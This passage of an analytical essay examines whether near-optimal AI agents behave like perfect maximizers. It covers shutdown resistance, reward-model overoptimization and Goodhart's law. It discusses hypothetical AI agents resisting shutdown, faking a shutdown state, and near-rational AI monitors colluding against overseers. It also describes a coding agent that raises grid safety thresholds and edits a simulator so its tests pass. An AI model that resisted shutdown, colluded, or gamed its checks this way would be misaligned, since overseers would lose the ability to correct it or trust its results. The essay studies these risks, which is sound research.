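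Yudkowsky is right that a long list of goals doesn't make a maximizer safe. But he still assumes that a superintelligence adds up its goals with fixed weights and takes the action with the highest total, and Amodei doubts that assumption too. A model that adopts different personas in different conversations isn't maximizing such a total. The content of the goals also matters, since a strong enough aversion to disobedience can make accepting shutdown the highest-scoring action.

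Mowshowitz accepts that treating current models as psychologically complex is the best way to understand them, but he thinks the complexity is a way of coping with limitations and expects it to disappear as the limitations do. He says the same happens to people who become advanced enough in some area. This is the limiting-case defense applied to personality, but his evidence is mostly about skill. A chess grandmaster may play more like an engine than a beginner does, but she doesn't usually become single-minded in her friendships. Some of a model's complexity may likewise be part of its goals, in which case greater ability wouldn't remove it.

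In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes (2026) gives a more detailed reason to expect change. He grants that language models aren't ruthless by default, because he thinks they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless either. But he doesn't believe imitation can take AI far beyond what people already know. He expects that either developers will change language models so that they search for whatever actions bring about a desired result, or another kind of AI that works this way will overtake them. Byrnes thinks such systems are ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

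Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He argues that to invent new sciences and industries, as humans did, the models would have to keep or discard new ideas based on their results, and that over the centuries this would dilute what they had learned from people.

One commenter replied that humans also judge ideas by results, but their social instincts keep them from becoming ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might avoid ruthlessness too. The commenter also noted that reinforcement learning is already a growing share of language models' training, which makes it less certain that their abilities come mostly from imitation. Byrnes agrees that humans show that goal-seeking and kindness can coexist, but he thinks nobody knows how to build the equivalent of social instincts into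 AI. His argument gives good reason to expect that developers will push systems toward planning for results, but weaker reason to expect that planning will drive out everything else, since it hasn't done so in humans.

### Better than people, not perfect

Defenders can accept that AI will never be close to perfect and answer that it only has to be better than people. Chess is the clearest example. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, the chess engine Stockfish is rated about 3,700, while the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. If the two ratings are comparable, Stockfish should score more than 100 points for each one Carlsen scores, but the comparison is doubtful because engines and people rarely play each other in rated games.

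Yet Stockfish misjudges some positions that a beginner can judge correctly. In a fortress, one side has extra pieces but no way to break through, so the other side can move its king back and forth until the game is drawn. Stockfish may rate the side with more pieces as winning until its search reaches the draw required by the rules after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

A commenter explained that fortresses are fairly rare and that developers test every change by having versions of Stockfish play one another. Historically, detecting fortresses hadn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thought somebody could easily fix the problem by accepting a slightly weaker engine. So the error survived intense optimization, but it doesn't help people much because they rarely get a fortress against Stockfish.

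The ideal of a perfect player is a good guide to whether such an engine will win, but a bad guide to how. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. Suppose you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You would assign the same probabilities to either program's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and would have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably good for a reason you missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

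That confidence depends on the starting position. In 2020, Komodo, an engine weaker than Stockfish, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down, but no engine could win with only its king. People begin with control of the computers that AI runs on, and that advantage could be like having a few extra pawns or nearly all the pieces. Carlsmith argues that limiting an AI's options can make a real difference at intermediate levels of ability, even if it wouldn't stop a vastly more capable system.

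### Skill in pursuit of what?

The chess comparison covers only skill. We know Stockfish is trying to win because its developers built it to choose winning moves. We can't infer from its rating whether it would resist shutdown. Likewise, if we know an AI is better than people at strategy, we may be able to predict who would win a conflict, but not whether the AI would start one.

Defenders can try to apply the human standard to goals as well. Conquerors had conflicting motives, changed their minds and made blunders, but still seized whole countries. An AI that was no more consistent than they were, but far more skilled, could be extremely dangerous. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI must become perfectly coherent before it can take over.

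The human standard works less well for breadth and readiness, because people differ widely in both. Most have no wish to rule the world, and many would refuse even if offered the chance. An AI as ambitious as most people would pose little danger of a takeover, but one as ambitious as Napoleon would be a serious threat. A defender who uses the human standard here has to say which humans AI will resemble, and the chess results can't show which.

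### What could change the distance

Self-modification could bring a system closer to the ideal much faster than training does, particularly if the system is skilled enough to repair itself with little effort. But it would become more consistent only if it wanted to, and it might not, since repairing its preferences can mean giving some of them up. An AI that puts a high value on following instructions could also modify itself to follow them more reliably, which would increase its skill and consistency without making it any more willing to seize power.

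Competition adds another kind of pressure. *Agency and Coherence* contrasts an agent that trains alone with one surrounded by coherent rivals. The lone agent loses resources only when it stumbles into a situation that exposes its inconsistencies, whereas rivals will look for such situations. Most AI systems train alone, so the pressure on them could rise after developers release them into markets full of other AI agents. Competition may also increase readiness, since obeying the law can reduce an AI's profits.

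Developers can also choose to stop short of the limiting case. Carlsmith expects companies to want AI that pursues results over months or years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build AI that cares about the whole future of the universe. An AI that cares only about how many paperclips it makes this quarter gains nothing from seizing factories if that would take two years, however skilled it is. Even shorter horizons may be enough for some jobs, such as watching other AI systems for suspicious behavior. Carlsmith accepts that people will want some AI systems with longer horizons, and those systems will need other strong reasons to reject opportunities to take power.

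One developer's restraint affects only its own systems. Amodei believes that if one company declines to build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast, and that authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in a democracy stopped. If he is right, the arrival premise depends most on the least cautious developers able to build a system that could take over.

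## Do near-maximizers behave like maximizers?

A system can be close to a perfect maximizer in value, meaning it gets almost as much expected utility, or in behavior, meaning it takes mostly the same actions. The nearness premise is about behavior, since people want to know whether a real system would resist shutdown. But training rewards high scores, and researchers who study near-optimal agents usually define them by value too, so a defender has to explain why a system that is close in value would also be close in behavior.

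### Many ways to score almost the best

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) calls a policy ε-optimal if, from every situation, its expected total reward is less than ε below the best attainable. The definition sets no direct condition on the policy's actions.

Machine learning researchers call the set of models that perform within ε of the best a Rashomon set. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that when this set is large, many qualitatively different models meet the same standard. The variety can remain even at the optimum, since, according to *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), one objective can have several optimal policies, which typically visit different states or take different actions.

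How much we can infer about a particular choice from a score depends on the action gap, the difference in expected value between the best action and the second best. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes a trade-off in which a learning system is more likely to confuse the two actions when the gap is small, but loses less expected value by choosing wrongly.

The action gap covers only a single departure from the best action. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) therefore compares whole policies and proves that two different ones can be arbitrarily close in value. Suppose an agent can take one paperclip now or wait a step for two, and a paperclip one step later counts γ times as much as one now. Waiting is worth 2γ, so the options tie at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.501, a perfect maximizer always waits, but an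 agent that always takes the single paperclip scores only 0.2% lower.

Learned preferences between actions can also be unstable. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied algorithms such as DQN, which learns to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action. The action with the highest estimate changed in a large fraction of states within a few learning updates. Many of these changes were probably between actions of nearly equal value, since otherwise the agents' scores would have fluctuated sharply.

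### An agent that settles for 98%

A near-maximizer might accept any action whose value is within 2% of the best. Some researchers would build such tolerance into AI as a safety measure. If complying with a shutdown order is worth 0.99 and resisting is worth 1.00, the agent may do either. If complying is worth 1,000 and resisting is worth 1,000,000, the agent accepts nothing below 980,000, so it will not comply. Its tolerance is the same in both cases, but we can predict its choice only when the gap between the options is larger than that tolerance.

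In the opening shutdown example, accepting was worth 100 paperclips and resisting was worth 6,000. Even an agent content with 2% of the best option's value would resist, because 2% of 6,000 is 120, which is more than accepting was worth. An agent that settles for 98% can differ from a perfect maximizer only if the chance of making 10,000 paperclips by resisting is between 0.98% and about 1.02%. The nearness premise works best in cases like this, which can arise whenever an agent's utility keeps growing with its resources.

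When the goal is modest, a near-maximizer can stop where a maximizer would continue. Bostrom describes a maximizer that wants just 32 paperclips and keeps checking its count. If it is 99% sure that it has succeeded, more checking can raise its expected utility by only about 1%, so an agent that accepts 98% of the maximum could either stop or keep checking.

A near-maximizer can also skip the most extreme steps in a plan if they add little. If it can make 1,000,000 paperclips by resisting shutdown and 1,010,000 by also seizing every factory on earth, it can settle for the first plan. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that catastrophe arguments often overlook such differences of degree. He thinks they must show that AI would seek permanent control over humanity, and that reasons for seeking some power don't establish this. But if seizing the factories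 would yield a trillion paperclips, a near-maximizer could no longer settle for a million.

A margin of 2% also depends on where the utility scale starts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the zero point and the unit open, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding 99 million to both options in the high-stakes case makes complying worth 99,001,000 and resisting worth 100,000,000. A perfect maximizer still resists, but complying is now within 1% of the best option, so the agent with the 2% margin may comply. A count of paperclips has a natural zero, but most goals don't, so anyone who calls a system with such a goal near-optimal has to say what the margin is a percentage of.

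A system can also be extremely close to optimal on average and still accept shutdown every time. Suppose it completes a million runs, typically making 10,000 paperclips in each, and its operators try to switch it off in only one. It accepts, giving up 5,900 expected paperclips. This lowers its average by 0.0059 paperclips per run, less than a ten-thousandth of 1%. Gunter and colleagues' definition rules this out, because it requires the policy to be close to optimal from every situation, including those in which operators try to switch it off. But training scores are averages, so a high score doesn't show that a policy meets this definition. The score may also be only a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what developers want.

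### A noisy chooser

An agent might also fall short by making random errors. In a common model of imperfect choice, the agent resists shutdown with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)),

where d is how much more utility it expects from resisting than from complying, and T is the amount of noise. With a great deal of noise, the agent might as well toss a coin. As T shrinks to zero, the agent approaches a perfect maximizer. The table gives its probability of resisting.

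| Gain from resisting (d) | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 73% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Every row approaches 100% as T shrinks, since a perfect maximizer takes any positive gain. But the agent resists 99% of the time only once T is below about d/4.6, which is 0.0022 for a gain of 0.01 and 0.000022 for a gain of 0.0001. However small the noise is, some gains are too small for the agent to act on reliably. Nguyen and Frigg call this type of convergence pointwise, meaning that the limit is regular for each gain taken separately, but how close a system must be to the limit can differ from one gain to the next.

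The agent's score behaves much better than its choices do. Its expected loss is d times the probability that it complies, or

d / (1 + exp(d/T)).

The agent's expected loss from complying is never more than about 0.28T, however much it would gain by resisting. It makes mistakes less often when they would lower its score more. At T = 0.001, its expected score is always within 0.0003 of the best possible, yet it complies almost half the time when resisting would gain it 0.0001.

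*Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more general result for agents that make many decisions in a row. Their shortfall is at most

C exp(−Γ/T),

where C is a constant and Γ is the smallest gap between a best action and a worse one in any state. If even one state has a tiny gap, the guarantee becomes useful only when there is very little noise.

Noise can also make a well-designed agent dangerous. If complying is better by 0.01 and T is 0.1, the agent still resists about 48% of the time. Even an agent that resists only 1% of shutdown orders has less than a 0.01% chance of obeying 1,000 in a row. So developers can't conclude that a system is safe just because a perfect maximizer with the same goal would comply.

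The formula assumes that errors are random and that larger gains overcome them. A system like Grace's tidying robot, which never considers resisting, would comply however much it could gain by resisting. When the gain is large, the system isn't close to optimal in that situation, so it isn't a counterexample to the nearness premise. But developers may build systems like this, in which case the arrival premise fails.

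### How much would resisting gain?

The best-known theorems about power-seeking don't establish how large d is. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, swap its rewards among the possible states, and count how many of the resulting functions favor each option. Under certain conditions, at least as many favor keeping options open as favor shutting down.

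Suppose an agent can shut down for good or stay on and choose one of two jobs, and the three outcomes have rewards of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 in some order. Staying on is best in four of the six possible orders. But shutting down is always within 2% of the best, so an agent that settles for 98% of the maximum reward could accept shutdown in all six. If the rewards are 0, 50 and 100 instead, staying on is still best in four orders, but the same agent resists shutdown in all four. Counting the reward functions that favor staying on therefore doesn't show whether such an agent will resist.

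Thorstad has another objection to counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, so adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make AI harmless. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that concedes that the number of states isn't what matters.

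The theorems still give a reason to look for large gains, but a defender has to estimate the gains for the goals AI is likely to have. An AI's stated preferences may not be enough to make that estimate. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment ranked some outcomes far above others, yet wrote no better when a preferred outcome was supposedly at stake.

### Cooperation between nearly rational players

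When one agent acts alone, ignoring a gain of 2 lowers its payoff by at most 2. With several agents, ignoring small gains can have much larger effects, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do.

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of embedded agents 100 times. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the last round, each player does better by defecting, since the other can't punish them in a later round. Knowing this, they have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If both are perfectly rational, and each knows that the other is, they defect throughout and get 100 points each.

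Now suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Each gets 300 points. The best either could do against such an opponent is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, for 99 × 3 + 5 = 302 points, a gain of only 0.02 per round. If both players ignore gains that small, neither has a reason to change strategy, and game theorists call the result an ε-equilibrium. Each player scores within 1% of what their best reply would earn, but gets three times as much as perfectly rational players do.

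The economist Roy Radner introduced this idea in 1980, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. He studied firms that repeatedly decide how much to produce and are satisfied with nearly optimal replies to one another. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, they can sustain a cartel for any given length of time. But every equilibrium is close to ordinary competition when there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, so even here near-rational behavior sometimes stays close to the rational prediction.

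*Cooperation for pennies* (Conlon, 1996) finds that in a broad class of finitely repeated games, very small amounts of irrationality can support full cooperation until shortly before the end. The amount of irrationality assumed hardly affects behavior, so players can become steadily more rational for a long time without starting to act like perfectly rational players.

If the length of the game is fixed, near-maximizers do eventually behave like maximizers as their tolerance shrinks. In the 100-round game, players who ignore only gains of up to 0.01 per round would no longer accept cooperating to the end. But if the game lasts 1,000 rounds, defecting in the last one gains just 0.002 per round, and cooperation is acceptable again. The outcome depends on whether the players' tolerance shrinks faster than the game grows. AI systems may well become more precise while also taking on longer tasks,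 so greater precision alone wouldn't determine whether they behave like maximizers.

The time at which players judge a gain also matters. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) studies a version in which defecting in the final round gains 1 point and later points count for less. If each round's delay reduces a point's value by 5%, a gain of 1 point that is 100 rounds away is worth about 0.006 at the start. Players who ignore anything below 0.01, judged from the start, can plan to cooperate throughout. If they apply the same threshold when they reach the final round, the gain is a full point and they defect. By backward induction, the only equilibrium is then to defect in every round. An AI could likewise find a plan to accept shutdown almost optimal when it makes the plan, but far from optimal when someone presses the button.

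Near-rationality doesn't guarantee cooperation, because defecting throughout is still an equilibrium. Other patterns are also possible. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, analyze players who forgive a first defection after a limited punishment but punish a second one until the end. Several lengths of punishment can work in the same game, so predicting which pattern players will follow requires knowing more than how rational they are.

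Cooperation between AI systems might be welcome in some settings, but it could undermine oversight when people use some systems to monitor others. Perfect maximizers might have no reason to cover for each other if they know when their relationship will end, while slightly imperfect ones could still collude against their overseers. Near-maximizers could therefore be more dangerous than maximizers in this respect.

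### Small errors that add up

In 1985, the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used similar reasoning to explain recessions. Their argument depends on how flat a profit curve is near its peak. Suppose a firm that charges p dollars makes a profit of

100 − (p − 10)².

A firm's profit is highest at a price of $10. At $10.50, the price is 5% too high, but profit is only 0.25% below its maximum. At $10.10, the price is 1% too high and profit is 0.01% below its maximum. Near the peak, a firm's profit can therefore be much closer to its maximum than its price is to the best price.

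If the money supply falls by 5%, perfectly rational firms cut their prices and wages by 5% and keep producing as much as before. If some firms don't adjust, each loses very little, but together they can noticeably reduce output and employment. *Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations* finds that small departures from rationality can also have noticeable aggregate effects in competitive markets. In the classical theory, higher demand raises prices and leaves output unchanged. But if a fraction of firms expand production when demand rises, which is nearly rational for them, total output rises and falls with demand.

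Whether small errors spread in this way depends on how others respond to them. If firms want to keep their prices in line with their rivals', a few that fail to adjust will hold back the rest. But if each firm gains by doing the opposite of the others, a few rational firms can offset many errors. Copies of the same AI model complicate this because they are likely to share the same errors. If a million copies each take slightly more risk than their owners would want, each owner loses almost nothing, but the public could face a serious danger.

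### Fixing one flaw at a time

Optimization often removes flaws gradually, but a system with fewer flaws may not behave more like the ideal, as the theory of the second best shows. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an optimum, meeting the remaining conditions may no longer be desirable. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that when two or more conditions are violated, removing one violation may not help, and adding another could even be an improvement.

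Suppose a monopoly runs a polluting factory. Each unit costs $2 to make and does $4 of harm, and the price at which people will buy q units is 10 − q dollars. The best output for society is 4 units, where the price equals the full cost of $6. The monopolist ignores the pollution, which would lead it to produce too much, but it also restricts output to keep the price high. These effects happen to cancel, so it produces 4 units, and society gains $8 after subtracting the harm. If the government breaks up the monopoly without taxing pollution, competition raises output to 8 units and the gain falls to zero.

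An AI could have offsetting flaws too. Suppose accepting shutdown is worth 100 paperclips, and resisting has a 0.5% chance of yielding 10,000. Resisting is worth only 50 on average, so a perfect maximizer complies. An imperfect agent thinks its chance is 2%, but it also undervalues large numbers, treating 10,000 paperclips as 4,000. It calculates that resisting is worth 0.02 × 4,000 = 80, so it complies as well. If developers correct only the undervaluing, it calculates 200 and resists, so removing one flaw has made it stop acting like a perfect maximizer.

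Training that covered this exact situation would discourage the change, since resisting shutdown makes fewer paperclips on average. But correcting how the agent values large numbers could help with thousands of other tasks and cause trouble only in a rare shutdown.

Economists disagree about how to act when they don't know which flaws offset one another. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when policymakers can achieve neither the full optimum nor the second best, they should still, under quite general conditions, meet the ideal's requirements one by one. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejects this because the effect of any one change depends on the context. The dispute may be relevant beyond economics, since *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics of the second-best theorem from its economic interpretation and extends it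 to abstract principles about what people ought to do. The theorem shows that removing a flaw can't be assumed to improve things, but it doesn't show that doing so usually makes them worse.

### A theorem about shutdown

Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also shut down in a slightly different one. They start with an environment in which every policy within ε of optimal reaches a shutdown state within N steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so within N + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if their rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another are close.

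The theorem applies only if the new environment contains no state that closely resembles shutdown without being shutdown. To show why, the researchers add a state in which the agent "plays dead". It does nothing noticeable there, but at each step it can take an action that has a tiny chance of returning it to work. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the agent will typically seem to be off for thousands of steps. Even when the two environments are arbitrarily similar, the near-optimal policies in the new one never really shut down.

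In this construction, the new environment sends the agent to the fake shutdown state whenever it would have reached the real one, so the example is as much about a faulty off switch as about a deceptive agent. It does show that testers could miss a difference that matters, because the difference barely changes the agent's expected reward.

Gunter and colleagues also note that the theorem may apply only when the environments are extremely similar, and that an agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first. They think it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever build a near-optimal agent for real-world goals, although one may be possible in restricted settings such as chess. The tension between the nearness and arrival premises therefore remains.

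### When defenders can rely on closeness

A defender needs to show that every policy close enough to the best one resists shutdown. This is most plausible when the agent gains a great deal by resisting, gives up little to do so, and doesn't depend on how other agents respond. The opening example meets these conditions, so the noisy chooser's exact degree of rationality hardly matters. With a gain of 5,900 paperclips, it resists more than 99.99% of the time even when T is 600.

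The inference from maximizers to near-maximizers is much weaker when the agent can nearly satisfy its goal without resisting, or when developers know only its average score. It is also weak for conclusions about how far an agent will go, since the last few steps toward total control may add little to its utility. When several AI systems interact, even a correct prediction of each one's best reply can be a poor guide to what they will do together.

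Making resistance use up more resources would reduce the gain from it, but this gives people little reason to prefer a near-maximizer to a perfect one. If resisting used up 5,800 paperclips' worth of resources in the opening example, it would still yield 200 paperclips, twice as many as accepting, so the agent that settles for 98% would resist. That agent might comply only if resisting used up at least about 5,898 paperclips' worth, and anything above 5,900 would deter a perfect maximizer too.

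## How harm from a flawed objective grows with optimization

Besides warning that an AI may resist shutdown, people use the idealized maximizer to argue that an AI with a slightly wrong objective would ruin nearly everything people value if it pursued that objective hard enough. This could happen even if the AI never resisted its operators, as long as they didn't stop it in time.

The argument is a stronger version of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law grew out of a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in the 1970s. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that tries to maximize its number of publications. It may produce more good research at first, but later its members flood the journals with variations of the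 same paper. Goodhart's law implies only that the number of publications becomes a worse guide to how much good research the department produces. A catastrophe requires that what people value decline by a huge amount as the measure improves.

### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how such a decline could happen. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point, raising one attribute means lowering another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score better on that objective.

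One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best possible result is 5 of each, for a utility of 20. But diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

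Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources evenly toward revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20. If it continues until the objective reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1, diversity and well-being are 0, and the total is 14.1, which leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

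Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. If any of these attributes were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise its score.

They also prove that, if the attributes left out of an incomplete objective can fall far enough, optimizing any such objective eventually drives utility below any given level exactly when a condition called compactness holds. Compactness roughly means that utility can't stay above a given level while some attribute is pushed toward plus or minus infinity.

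Neth argues that compactness doesn't explain the failure. In his example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. The best attainable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximizes only happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. This leaves people worse off if they started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but better off if they started with 2 of each, a total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether people end up worse off. If beauty could fall to −10, the total would end at about −5.7 from either start.

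Compactness is also too demanding, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. Optimization could do great harm even if there were a limit to how bad things could get.

Neth proposes a condition he calls actual balance. It requires that some attribute missing from the objective is above its minimum today, and that every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. When the condition holds, complete optimization leaves people worse off than they started. In his example, this is true when they start with 3 of each but not when they start with 2.

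This condition suits the argument about AI better, since people want to know whether they would be worse off than they are now. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion, because anyone who accepts that the objective omits something we can't do without has already accepted most of that conclusion.

These theorems are about where optimization ends, and Neth notes that they don't cover how quickly it gets there. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3, and the AI never gives up more beauty than it has to. When happiness reaches 4, beauty is 2, so the total is back to 6 and people are as well off as at the start. The AI has by then achieved 94% of the maximum happiness, so all of the net harm comes from the last 6%. An AI that gave up more beauty than it had to could do harm immediately.

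### Past the peak

Researchers have measured this kind of decline in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and the language model may learn to exploit the proxy's errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimized against the smaller models. Because the large model could score every answer, the researchers could track its "true" reward as the smaller models' proxy reward rose.

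In one method, best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. The researchers measured how far this moves the results from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n it is about ln n − 1. If d is its square root, the true reward is approximately

R = d(a − bd),

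where a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, returns to zero at d = 10 and is negative after that. For reinforcement learning, the best formula was d(a − b log d), which falls more gradually. It returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out as its peak, compared with twice as far for best-of-n.

In both formulas, the true reward falls without limit as d grows, however small b is. But reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would require choosing from about 200 billion answers, and reaching d = 10 would require more than 10⁴³. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000, the most they tested, where d is about 3.2. This is the kind of advance prediction that Ngo wanted from Yudkowsky, although it concerns reward models and not agents with goals.

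The researchers cautioned against extrapolating much further, because a more capable system might deliberately manipulate the proxy. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n does for the same improvement. So the distance d doesn't measure optimization pressure consistently across methods, and a distance that is safe under one method may not be safe under another.

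They found that reward models trained on more data were harder to exploit, but they couldn't find a clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found one. With M human comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

More optimization therefore helps only until K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. The formula fit well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which were judged by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of humans.

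Aouad and colleagues also prove that for any K, however large, some proxy achieves a gain within a constant factor of the ceiling. Limited data therefore doesn't make a collapse inevitable, since the true reward can level off if the proxy is good enough.

### Rare large errors

The outcome in the limit depends heavily on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Suppose the true values of the options follow a standard normal distribution. One proxy adds normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. Another is exact for 999 options in every 1,000, but a glitch adds 100 points to the remaining one. The table gives the average true value of the options whose proxy scores exceed a threshold.

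| Proxy score above | Normal errors | Rare glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.0 |
| 102 | 51 | 2.4 |

At a threshold of 2, the glitchy proxy is better. At 4, about 97% of the selected options are glitches, and their true value is no better than average. Once the threshold passes 100, even a glitched option needs a good true value to qualify, so the average true value of the selected options rises again.

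The values in both columns grow without bound. The glitchy proxy is nearly useless for thresholds from about 4 to 99, but someone who looked only at the limit would conclude that it was safe.

If selection keeps finding larger errors in the score, the true value may never recover. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true value back to where it started. Despite the paper's title, this means only that optimization achieves nothing. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, the average true value can grow without limit.

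Developers often penalize a model's KL divergence from its starting model to keep it from exploiting its reward model. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally write something that gets an enormous score by mistake. Its average proxy reward could then be arbitrarily high, even though it barely differs from the starting model and is no more useful.

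The researchers also tested two open-source reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This is modest reassurance about those two models. It is weaker evidence about future AI, and the researchers think real errors probably aren't independent of true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They also found that heavy-tailed errors are the dangerous kind. But Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that this can be misleading when errors depend on the goal. They analyze a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is doing worst. When the proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average value of the goal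 is roughly

(1/m)ᵇ⁻¹,

where a larger b means that the errors have a lighter tail. At m = 10 this is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5, so the lighter tail is worse. To predict what optimization will do, developers would have to know where the errors occur as well as how large they get.

Even a small error in an objective can make the best policy ignore the real goal, depending on where the error occurs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an objective that mistakenly rewards an agent for having something that is useful only as a means. Suppose reaching the real goal earns 100 points, but the agent then has to wait 1,000 steps for another chance, so pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points per step. If the objective also gives 5 points per step for holding on to the means, the best policy is to hold on to it forever and never pursue the goal. The mistaken reward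 is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but the agent can collect it at every step.

### When competence is the danger

Many theorems about flawed objectives don't distinguish missing an optimum from causing a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two reference points. Baseline value is what people would have if nobody deployed the AI. Orthogonal value is what they would have in a world that bore no relation to their preferences. Orthogonal value is usually far lower, because people have spent centuries improving the world and evolved to suit conditions such as its oxygen supply. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might leave 99.99, while an AI that leaves 10 has undone 90% of what made the world good for people.

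In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed objective about outcomes would tend toward the bad end of this scale. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading exceeds a threshold, so the agent raises the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do either.

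The utility company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them. But according to the paper's main theorem, ruling out enough bad outcomes in advance takes an enormous amount of information. The designer has to specify a safe outcome and backups, possibly billions of them, in case the AI can't achieve the first one.

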